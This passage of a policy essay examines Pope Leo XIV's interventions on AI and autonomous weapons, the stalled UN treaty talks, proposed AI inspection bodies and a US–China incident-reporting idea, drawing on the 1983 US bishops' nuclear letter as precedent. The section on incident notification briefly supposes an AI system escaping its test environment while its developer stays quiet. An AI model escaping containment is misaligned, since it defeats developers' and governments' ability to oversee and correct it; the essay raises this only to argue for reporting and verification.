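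The Holy See also defends the ban by arguing, like the 14 scholars who supported Anthropic in court, that a machine can't judge whether an attack is proportionate or spares civilians. According to InfoVaticana, the Holy See believes these judgements need "unique and irreplaceable" human virtues. The United States argued the opposite in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, saying that automated targeting can be more precise and so spare civilians. Better machines would strengthen the American argument without weakening the Vatican's. A government that cares only about the number of civilian deaths will want to see test results, but the Holy See has no reason to think they could settle the question.

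Those scholars had relied on Catholic just war teaching, but in the week of the conference Cardinal Michael Czerny said in Sofia that Leo considers just war theory outdated. InfoVaticana notes that the working paper avoids the issue by arguing from international humanitarian law (the laws of war). That law has the same requirements of distinction and proportionality, so the diplomats lose little by leaving the theory out.

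The Holy See is an observer at the UN General Assembly and has no vote. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4. A year later it adopted another, by 166 votes to 3, which took note of the idea of banning some of these weapons and regulating others. Such resolutions aren't binding. The United States voted for the first two but against another in 2025. American policy had hardened against new rules that year, the same year Leo began to speak about AI.

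### Where the talks stand

The review conference ran a day past its scheduled end on 20 November 2026 and closed without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous technology.

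The convention's 128 parties agreed that a group of government experts should write an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. They will decide whether it binds them only after it is written. This goes a little further than the group's 2023 mandate, which was to formulate "elements" of an instrument. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, Julien Thöni, called the result a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted it, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots considered it diluted.

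The experts' mandate does not restrict anyone, which is why the Holy See had wanted a moratorium while they work. After that, governments would still have to ratify a binding protocol, so it is very unlikely to take effect before 2029.

Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to one. Six of the seven countries that led the push in Geneva (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and Panama) have historically Catholic populations, while the seventh, New Zealand, does not. This pattern alone doesn't show papal influence, because Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand also campaigned for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons and have long supported disarmament under governments of very different religious views. Evidence of Church influence would have to come from inside these countries' foreign ministries.

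Under the consensus rule, more supporters don't help unless the holdouts change their position. Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as governments did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The Holy See took this route with the nuclear ban treaty, signing and ratifying it on the day the treaty opened for signature. No nuclear-armed state has joined. Such a treaty can still make a weapon disreputable and harder to buy, but fear of a rival can undo it. In 2025, five countries that border Russia moved to leave the landmine treaty.

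A treaty on autonomous weapons would also be hard to verify. Two drones with the same hardware can differ only in whether their software waits for a person's approval before attacking, and an army could change that with an update shortly before an attack. Inspectors would learn more from logs of past attacks than from examining the drones, so the rule on traceable decisions matters for enforcement as well as for morality.

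### Leo's speeches to UNESCO and the AI researchers

Outside the weapons talks, the Holy See has mostly presented the encyclical to international bodies and asked them to act. In July 2026, Leo XIV sent greetings to the AI for Good summit in Geneva, which a UN agency organises, to introduce a video presentation of the encyclical (*Message of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV*, 2026).

On 25 September, Pope Leo XIV spoke in Paris at UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, where the Holy See has had an observer mission since 1952. In *Viaggio Apostolico in Francia* (Leo XIV, 2026), he invited the delegates to think of UNESCO as a place where humanity reflects on itself, its history and its future. He warned against AI becoming "an instrument of domination and injustice", according to Euronews' *Pope* (2026). *Pope Leo at UNESCO* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his argument that AI can correlate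 data but can't tell anyone what life means. *At UNESCO, pope laments paradox of celebrating AI while human dignity ‘discarded’* (Arocho Esteves, 2026) describes his complaint that people celebrate AI while setting human dignity aside for efficiency and productivity.

UNESCO is a natural audience for that argument, but it has little power over the AI race. Its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI doesn't bind the member states that adopted it. The United States had already announced that it would leave the organisation at the end of 2026.

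Leo was more specific on 30 October, when he addressed a Vatican meeting that the Pontifical Academy for Life organised and co-sponsored with the Future of Life Institute. He told the participants, in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026), that they probably shared a certain unease. People know which direction to take, he said, but aren't doing enough to move forward. He then made five points:

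1. People can still choose the future of AI, and may have to reject some uses of it.
2. Machines are tools, and giving them rights or legal personality could leave injured people facing "a faceless entity".
3. People must never delegate certain decisions, including those about life, freedom and the use of force.
4. AI should serve the common good, and its benefits should reach those most in need.
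5. The world needs institutions that can put known ethical principles into practice.

Under the first point, Leo said that those who see AI development merely as a race to win may look only at the finish line and forget the people left behind. He added that a reliable system is worth more than an exceptionally powerful one "whose consequences cannot be adequately foreseen or controlled". This is closer to the labs' worry about losing control than the phrase "disarming AI" is. But it is a judgement about which system is better, so a lab could agree with it and keep racing to build one that is both powerful and reliable.

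The five points do not include the ban on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute wants, though a government that "rejected" some uses of AI might start with such a ban. The meeting also gave the Vatican's in-house AI commission a chance to talk to specialists, according to the Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026). Such a commission can help the pope's departments and diplomats decide what to ask for, but it has no authority over labs or governments.

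### What the institutions would have to do

Leo called the institutions perhaps the most urgent need. He wanted them to have "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability", so that people can examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain remedies for harm. Several existing bodies already do part of this.

| Need | What it would take | Who does some of it now | Main shortfall |
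|---|---|---|---|
| Shared standards | Agreed tests, and thresholds at which a developer must act | UNESCO, the OECD and the International Organization for Standardization | Their standards are voluntary, and none obliges a lab to stop |
| Independent oversight | Inspectors with access to models, records and data centres, whom the developer doesn't control | The European Union's AI Office and national AI security institutes | Nobody can inspect labs in both the United States and China |
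| Remedies | A tribunal that an injured person can reach and a company must obey | National courts | People harmed by a foreign company often have nowhere to sue |

The strongest of these bodies is a regional one, the European Commission. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Its power comes from the size of the European market, since companies that want European customers have to comply. A lab that kept its best model for internal use would largely escape this oversight.

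The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The panel reviews evidence, much as climate scientists do for governments, but has no power to inspect laboratories. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding AI treaty for signature in 2024, and the Holy See was among the states that negotiated it. Governments don't have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, and it excludes national defence altogether, although these are the areas in which states compete hardest.

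In 2021 the Holy See proposed an International Organisation for Artificial Intelligence, which InfoVaticana describes as a body to supervise the development of AI systems. The Holy See revived the proposal in its November 2026 paper. The obvious model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work in 1957. Countries without nuclear weapons accept its inspectors and in return get help with peaceful nuclear technology. Leo's demand that poor countries share in the benefits of AI could form the basis of a similar bargain, because a government that receives computing power or medical models could lose them by refusing inspection.

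Under this bargain, the five countries that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept inspection only at sites they choose to offer. An AI agency on the same terms would inspect countries such as Kenya and Portugal thoroughly but leave out the United States and China, which have the most advanced labs. Ending that exemption would require both countries to admit inspectors with real power, which is what Peter Thiel fears.

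### The Trump–Xi notification mechanism

The United States and China have so far agreed only to explore a much smaller measure, a mechanism for reporting AI incidents that Trump and Xi discussed in September 2026. No public evidence links this to Leo or any other religious leader. Both governments had their own reasons to consider it after a summer of security incidents, and AI executives had also been asking for international coordination.

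The closest nuclear precedent is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about an accident or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Neither had to give up any warheads, and both kept building them for years. Notification can therefore work during a race, and it makes either side less likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

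An AI version would need a definition of an incident, a deadline and a channel that somebody always answers. Governments would also need a way to find out about incidents. In 1971 each army knew where its own warheads were. If an AI system escapes from a test environment, the company that built it will usually know first and may prefer to keep quiet. The FRONTIER Act would require American developers to report incidents, which could fill this gap for the United States, but Congress hasn't passed the Act. China would need something equivalent.

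Even a modest mechanism could provide some assurance, provided that each government reported embarrassing accidents and not only what the other side already knew.

### How the US bishops wrote about nuclear arms

The Vatican often treats AI and nuclear weapons together. *Pope's encyclical sparks Vatican summit on AI, nuclear disarmament* (Adibuah, 2026) reports on a three-day meeting at Castel Gandolfo in July. On 2 December, Pope Leo XIV encouraged Nobel Peace laureates to keep working so that AI may become "an instrument of peace", according to Catholic Standard's *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates*. Their summit also covered nuclear threats and the climate.

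The best precedent for a detailed religious intervention in an arms race is *The Challenge of Peace*, a letter that the US Catholic bishops began in November 1980 and approved on 3 May 1983 by 238 votes to 9. Joseph Bernardin, then archbishop of Cincinnati, led a committee of five whose members included Thomas Gumbleton, a leader of the Catholic peace movement, and John O'Connor, a former chief of Navy chaplains. The committee heard theologians, scientists, arms negotiators and officials, including Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger. It then circulated three drafts publicly, so anyone could compare them.

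The bishops saw no situation in which starting a nuclear war would be morally justified. They condemned attacks on civilian populations, even in retaliation. Following Pope John Paul II, they accepted nuclear deterrence only under strict conditions and as a step towards disarmament. They wanted the superpowers to halt the testing, production and deployment of new nuclear weapons through agreements that each could verify. The committee had softened "halt" to "curb" in its third draft, but the full conference voted to restore "halt".

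Reagan administration officials took the drafts seriously. William Clark, Reagan's national security adviser and a Catholic, wrote to Bernardin in late 1982 to complain that the bishops had misunderstood American policy. In January 1983 he assured them that the United States "does not target the Soviet civilian population as such". That month, Vatican officials and European bishops discussed the draft with the Americans in Rome, where some of the Europeans worried that ruling out first use would weaken NATO's defence against a Soviet invasion. The State Department welcomed the third draft as an improvement. Bernardin replied that the bishops and the government still differed significantly.

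The bishops questioned Clark's assurance, pointing out that American planners had identified 60 military targets in Moscow alone, so striking them would destroy the city whatever the purpose of the strike. This is a good example of how a moral criterion can be applied in practice. The bishops obtained a statement of policy from the government and used the number of targets to check it against their rule about proportion.

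### What the 1983 letter changed

In a 2015 article in the *Journal of Cold War Studies*, the historian Jared McBrady described how the Reagan administration tried to influence the letter through contacts with the bishops and the Vatican. These efforts show that officials feared the letter's effect on public support, but not that they changed a weapons programme because of it.

The House of Representatives passed a resolution for a nuclear freeze on 4 May 1983, the day after the bishops voted. The timing is weak evidence that the bishops influenced the House, because members had been debating the resolution since March. The Senate later rejected it. That November, the United States began deploying new medium-range missiles in Europe.

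Some evidence suggests that the letter affected Catholic opinion. Andrew Greeley, a sociologist and priest, compared national surveys from 1983 and 1984. The share of Catholics who thought the country spent too much on arms rose from 32% to 54%, while Protestant opinion hardly changed. The Protestant comparison makes this better evidence than most of the polls about Leo and AI. But the surveys included at most a few hundred Catholics, so the true rise could have been much smaller, and something other than the letter may have affected Catholics in particular.

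Scholars explain the later turn towards arms control in several ways. Lawrence Wittner, in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), gives much of the credit to the anti-nuclear movement, in which churches were one part among many. Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), argues that Reagan changed course by January 1984 because the events of the previous autumn, including a NATO exercise that frightened Soviet leaders, convinced him that war could start by accident. Others emphasise Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985. On any of these accounts, the bishops' letter was not decisive, but the bishops helped to make criticism of nuclear policy respectable among people who would never have joined a protest march.

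### Conditions for AI

Thiel's objection to Leo resembles one made against the Catholic bishops during the nuclear debate. The Catholic writer Michael Novak answered the bishops in 1983 with a long defence of deterrence, and critics like him warned that moral pressure would restrain only the West, since no bishop could lobby the Soviet leadership. The nuclear case partly supports both sides. The Soviet Union signed a treaty eliminating medium-range missiles in 1987, after which each country inspected the other's sites, but it did so under a new leader and after the United States had deployed its own missiles.

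AI is harder to restrain than nuclear weapons because private companies own it. Companies built nuclear weapons for the US government, which was their only customer, so a president could end a programme by cancelling the order. AI companies have millions of customers, and their investors expect growth. A freeze on frontier models would cost the companies revenue and anger their shareholders, whereas a freeze on warheads would have saved public money. Moral appeals therefore have to reach either a government willing to restrain its own firms or several firms at once.

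It may also give religious leaders an opening they lacked in the 1980s. In 1981 Bishop Leroy Matthiesen of Amarillo, Texas, asked workers at the nearby plant that assembled American nuclear weapons to consider quitting. Hardly any quit. AI researchers can find other work far more easily than the plant's employees could, and the signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" show that many are already worried.

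Countries could accept limits on nuclear weapons while keeping the ones they had, because a missile can deter an enemy without being launched. The bishops' conditional acceptance of deterrence depended on this. AI systems are valuable because people use them every day, so a country has no obvious way to benefit from owning one it never uses. Autonomous weapons are an intermediate case because they are weapons but are cheap enough for armies to use in ordinary battles.

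Verification is the most serious difference. Each superpower could check a good deal without the other's help, using satellites to count missile silos and seismographs to detect underground tests. Satellites can also find a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are training a more dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Better algorithms can make the same chips more productive, and a thief can copy a finished model onto a few drives. Inspectors would need access to the chips' records, and probably to the developers. When the bishops asked for a verifiable halt, engineers already knew how to verify much of it, whereas for AI, governments would first have to pay for the tools.
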